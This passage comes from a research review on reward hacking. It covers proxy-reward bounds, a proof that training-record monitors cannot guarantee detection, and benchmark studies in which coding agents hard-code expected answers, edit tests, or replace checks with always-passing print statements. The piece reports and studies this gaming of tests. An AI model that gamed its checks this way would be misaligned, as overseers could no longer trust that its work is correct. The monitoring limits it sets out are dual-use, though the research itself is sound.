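In the earlier example, with r = 0.8, G = 1.5 and χ² = 4, this guarantees a true gain of about 0.41, slightly more than the 0.375 from Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. The improvement comes from subtracting G² inside the root, which reduces the penalty for changes in behaviour that raise the proxy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng also found a weakness in ORPO's implementation. Its second network received too little training to estimate the divergence well, and the resulting policies still entered states that the reference policy never visited. More training reduced the problem. They report that their own policies earned higher worst-case rewards than ORPO's and remained competitive on the true reward. The higher worst-case rewards are less surprising, since their method optimises for them.

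A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. It lists the weights under which the policy would do worst, so that a designer can inspect them. Its advantage shrinks when the true reward depends on a feature that is not among the known ones, as in Pan and colleagues' COVID task, where the hacking came from omitting political cost.

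Someone must still choose r, the correlation between the proxy and a true reward that nobody can observe. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was r = 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for COVID and 0.9 for glucose. This doesn't require the true reward, but each value of r defines a different worst case, so the returns are hard to compare. They note that there is no principled way to choose the best value.

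### What a training record can reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that watching training closely, without any of these assumptions, cannot guarantee success. It studies language models that earn reward when an automatic checker, or verifier, accepts their answers. The verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

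Their argument compares two possible worlds, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, and training depends only on those verdicts, so the complete training record has the same distribution in both worlds. Any monitor that relies on the record alone must therefore raise the alarm equally often in each, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Even if the developer knows that some accepted answers are wrong, no such monitor can be guaranteed to identify which ones.

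In the traffic merge network, likewise, a training log of average speeds and driving decisions is identical whether the city cares about commute times or only about speed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to compression, because a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score.

Moya and colleagues extend the result to control. No correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers, and penalties for deviating from a reference policy have the same limit. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this because it assumes a known correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and that information has to come from outside the training record.

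Detectors may still work in practice, because the proof only rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible standard of correctness, and a real monitor can use background knowledge of what a good answer looks like. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested detectors on six training runs in which a grader scored language models against lists of criteria. The detectors were given the tasks, criteria, answers and proxy scores, but not the hidden reference signal, and had to find when hacking began. RHDA, a system built for this purpose, came closest. General-purpose coding agents often noticed the hacking but placed its start too early, misled by surface cues, or too late, after the shortcut had become widespread.

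Moya, Thornley and Lin propose auditing a sample of accepted answers for correctness and using the results to correct training. In their language model experiment, verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and the audit-based correction reversed the fall.

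## Has the link between capability and reward hacking held up in later work?

The link has held up in part. Later studies support the claim that training one model harder on a flawed reward can lower the true reward. Their results conflict on whether larger or stronger models hack more. They also offer little evidence that hacking appears suddenly at a particular model size.

No one appears to have published a replication of Pan and colleagues' model-size experiments. Other researchers have reused the environments to test prevention methods, and many papers cite the result, not always accurately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) correctly cites the paper for phase transitions in some settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) correctly says that most of the proxies led to hacking, as five of the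 nine did. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes the paper as a study of learning from human feedback, but Pan and colleagues wrote all their rewards by hand.

### Do larger models hack more?

Gao and colleagues ran an early test on language models. Developers who tune a chatbot on human feedback usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Human judgements were too expensive for a careful study, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements.

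Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from the optimisation. But both gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A second proxy, 250 times larger, gave similar results. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimise faster. They tested only two sizes, a fivefold difference, and acknowledge that they may have missed a trend. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, varied network size by a factor of at least 100.

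Two 2026 studies trained models of more sizes on a flawed reward and got opposite results. Yao, Wang and colleagues, in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. Their reward checked only the answer's form and strongly favoured refusals. Beigi, Jin and Huang, in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models against an incomplete set of tests, which a program could fool by, for example, returning an object that counts as equal to anything. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these tests and under 10% on the complete ones.

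| Parameters (billions) | Hacking rate, image questions | Hacking rate, coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | – | 8% |
| 2 | 42.6% | – |
| 4 | 33.2% | – |
| 7 | – | 48% |
| 8 | 19.1% | – |
| 14 | – | 65% |
| 32 | 18.3% | – |

The results may differ because one hack was harder than the other. Any model can refuse a question, so even the smallest one could fully exploit the image reward, while the larger ones were also better at the real task. Fooling a set of tests takes some programming skill that the smallest coding model may have lacked. If so, extra capability increases hacking when the exploit is hard to find or carry out, and can reduce it when the exploit is easy and the real task is hard.

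Both sets of figures have limitations. In the image study, a language model judged which answers were hacks. Even the 32-billion-parameter model, after training on the flawed reward, gave worse answers than its starting version in 54.9% of comparisons. A better reward, which also checked answers against a reference, cut the smallest model's hacking rate to 25.5%, a larger reduction than doubling its size achieved. In the coding study, the 7-billion-parameter result may come from a model without instruction tuning, since the score reported with it matches the untuned version's. The 14-billion-parameter model was instruction-tuned, so part of the increase between the two may not be due to size.

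### What do tests of released models show?

Other studies measure how often trained models cheat when they have the chance. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder that also contained the test script and the expected answers. An agent could solve the problem, copy the answers into its program or edit the tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems hacked less. Across all developers, hacking showed no significant trend over time.

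These rates rest on very few cases. In a separate comparison of the developers' own coding tools, GPT-5 hard-coded answers on one of 145 fair problems and Claude Sonnet 4 on three. Nine other problems had faulty or overly strict tests, some almost impossible to pass honestly. GPT-5 hard-coded answers on four of these and Sonnet 4 on three.

Anthropic has also reported less hacking in a newer model. Gabor and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model. On a set of coding tasks prone to hacking, Anthropic's classifier flagged 14% of Sonnet 4's runs but only 1% of Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic has not released the tasks and gives few details of the classifier, so outsiders can't check whether it counts the same behaviour as other studies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found hacking in 18 of 789 runs of GPT-5, or 2.3%, but a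 rate for one model doesn't show a trend.

A falling hacking rate on a fixed set of problems can also mislead because, as Gabor and colleagues acknowledge, models may now hack on harder tasks instead. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits, such as a hidden file containing the solution, in Wordle and two other puzzles, each at five levels of difficulty. Most models hacked more often as the puzzles got harder, which supports this concern. A newer model might therefore hack less on an old benchmark only because it finds more of the problems easy.

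Roth and colleagues also ranked twelve models on a larger set of games, reporting how often each one hacked and how often it won without hacking. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.33, calculated from the paper's published averages. It drops to about 0.08 without the weakest model, so skill at these games barely predicts how often a model hacks them.

*SpecBench* appears to show a clearer link. Its 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents can see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combine those features. The "reward hacking gap" is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps.

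But nearly all the models passed almost every visible test. When the visible pass rate is 100%, the gap is the share of hidden tests the program fails, so the trend may only mean that stronger models write better software. In one database task, an agent's program could join tables and group rows separately but failed when a query needed both. The agent made no attempt to cheat, yet its program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues classify deliberate exploits as rare.

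### Why might language models differ from the 2022 agents?

Pan and colleagues' networks learned from scratch, and their inputs did not include the city's goal of getting every car to its destination. A language model is given a description of the task and has learned from human writing what people usually mean by such descriptions. A more capable model may therefore be better at inferring the intended goal, as well as at finding exploits.

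Developers also train released models against cheating, and that training can change behaviour without removing the ability to cheat. Beigi and colleagues took a coding model that hacked about 40% of the time and switched its training to the complete tests. Its hacking rate fell to 3%, but it could still explain how to fool the flawed tests about as well as before. When they brought the flawed tests back, sustained hacking returned within 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time. A low hacking rate in a released model is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave after further training on a flawed reward.

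### Does more optimisation cause more hacking?

The evidence is stronger when researchers hold the model fixed and increase the optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured the resulting rise and fall in the gold score. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The change in gold score then follows

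R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers, and falls after that. For reinforcement learning, they fitted a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. They chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and then confirmed its predictions at up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly.

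The amount of human feedback also limits how much optimisation can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller. M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the divergence from the starting policy. When the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, increasing it from a thousand to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

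Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically. The occupancy measures of all possible policies (how often each one takes each action in each state) form a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. Each reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest, and training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises at first. Eventually the path reaches a side and has to follow it, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

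Suppose a cleaning robot earns one proxy point for each room it sweeps and one for each camera it covers. The owner values a swept room at 2 points and a covered camera at −1. There are 10 rooms and 30 cameras. Since both actions earn the same proxy reward, training increases them at the same rate until the robot sweeps 10 rooms and covers 10 cameras, for a proxy reward of 20 and a true reward of 10. With no rooms left to sweep, the robot can then increase its proxy reward only by covering more cameras. Once it covers all 30, the proxy reward is 40 and the true reward is −10.

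This account also suggests when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues watch how much proxy reward the policy gains per unit of change in its occupancy measure, which decreases as training hits more sides of the shape. They stop when it falls below

sin(θ) × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, after removing any part that cannot affect how policies rank, and θ is the largest angle that the designer thinks could separate the proxy from the true reward. In the robot example the angle is about 72 degrees and the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit while there are rooms to sweep and 1 per unit afterwards, so training stops when the rooms run out.

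They tested the rule in grid worlds and other small simulated environments, using randomly generated pairs of rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the chosen angle might decrease, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often rewards written by people would fail. The guarantee also no longer holds if a designer underestimates the angle.

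The same rise and fall occurs in language models. In Beigi and colleagues' main experiment, the score on the complete tests reached 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the score on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that when cheating began, the true reward levelled off in two models and dropped in two others. *SpecBench* cites Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which found that reinforcement learning after initial training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

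Capability may affect how soon a model hacks more than how much it hacks in the end. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared models that reason before answering with models that don't, training both on a reward that was easy to exploit. The reasoning models found the exploit sooner, but both kinds ended near the maximum rate of hacking.

Optimisation can also come from searching over finished programs, without any training. In *SpecBench*, agents repeatedly revised their code, and a search procedure used the visible tests to choose which version to develop. More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores and sometimes widened it, especially in the worst cases. On one task, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later selected a version that recognised the visible test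 programs and looked up their stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

### Does hacking begin suddenly?

Only the coding study by Beigi and colleagues reports anything like Pan and colleagues' phase transitions across model sizes. They describe the jump from 8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 48% at 7 billion as a threshold. But that jump spans more than two doublings in model size, so the rate rises by about 18 percentage points per doubling, close to the 17-point rise from 7 to 14 billion. On a logarithmic scale of model size, the three results lie almost on a straight line, so they fit a steady increase just as well as a threshold.

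Within a single training run, hacking can begin quickly, stop and return. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. For about the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own programs failed the new tests too. They then began solving the problems honestly. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always pass. The pattern appeared in both models across five random seeds.

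Models seem to return to hacking when they earn too little reward from solving problems honestly. When Wu and Tang gave the models easier problems, one kept solving them honestly, while the other, which solved fewer, went back to hacking. Hacking also returned sooner the fewer correct answers they let influence each training update. Being better at the real task can therefore keep a model from hacking, which may be one reason stronger models sometimes hack less.

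There may still be some warning before a rapid onset of hacking. Beigi and colleagues regularly asked their model whether given programs were correct, whether flawed tests would accept them and how the exploit worked. The share of hacks that the model fully understood passed 35% about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. At checkpoints where it hacked less than 5% of the time but scored high on these questions, its hacking rate twenty steps later averaged 37%.

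Small models can also provide a warning of reward hacking in some cases. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. This onset varied widely, even between repeated runs with identical settings, and models that hacked more at the start did not necessarily reach it sooner. Using five runs to predict the median onset in other runs of the same kind gave an average error of 23.5%.

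Deng and colleagues then fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset in a 4-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 11.3%. The prediction worked well despite Pan and colleagues' warning about extrapolating from small models. However, both models trained on the same pool of problems, and the simulator also used a sample of the larger model's answers from before training. The loopholes were also already known, and the small model could find them. Runs of a small model could not be used to predict the onset of an exploit that only a larger model could find.
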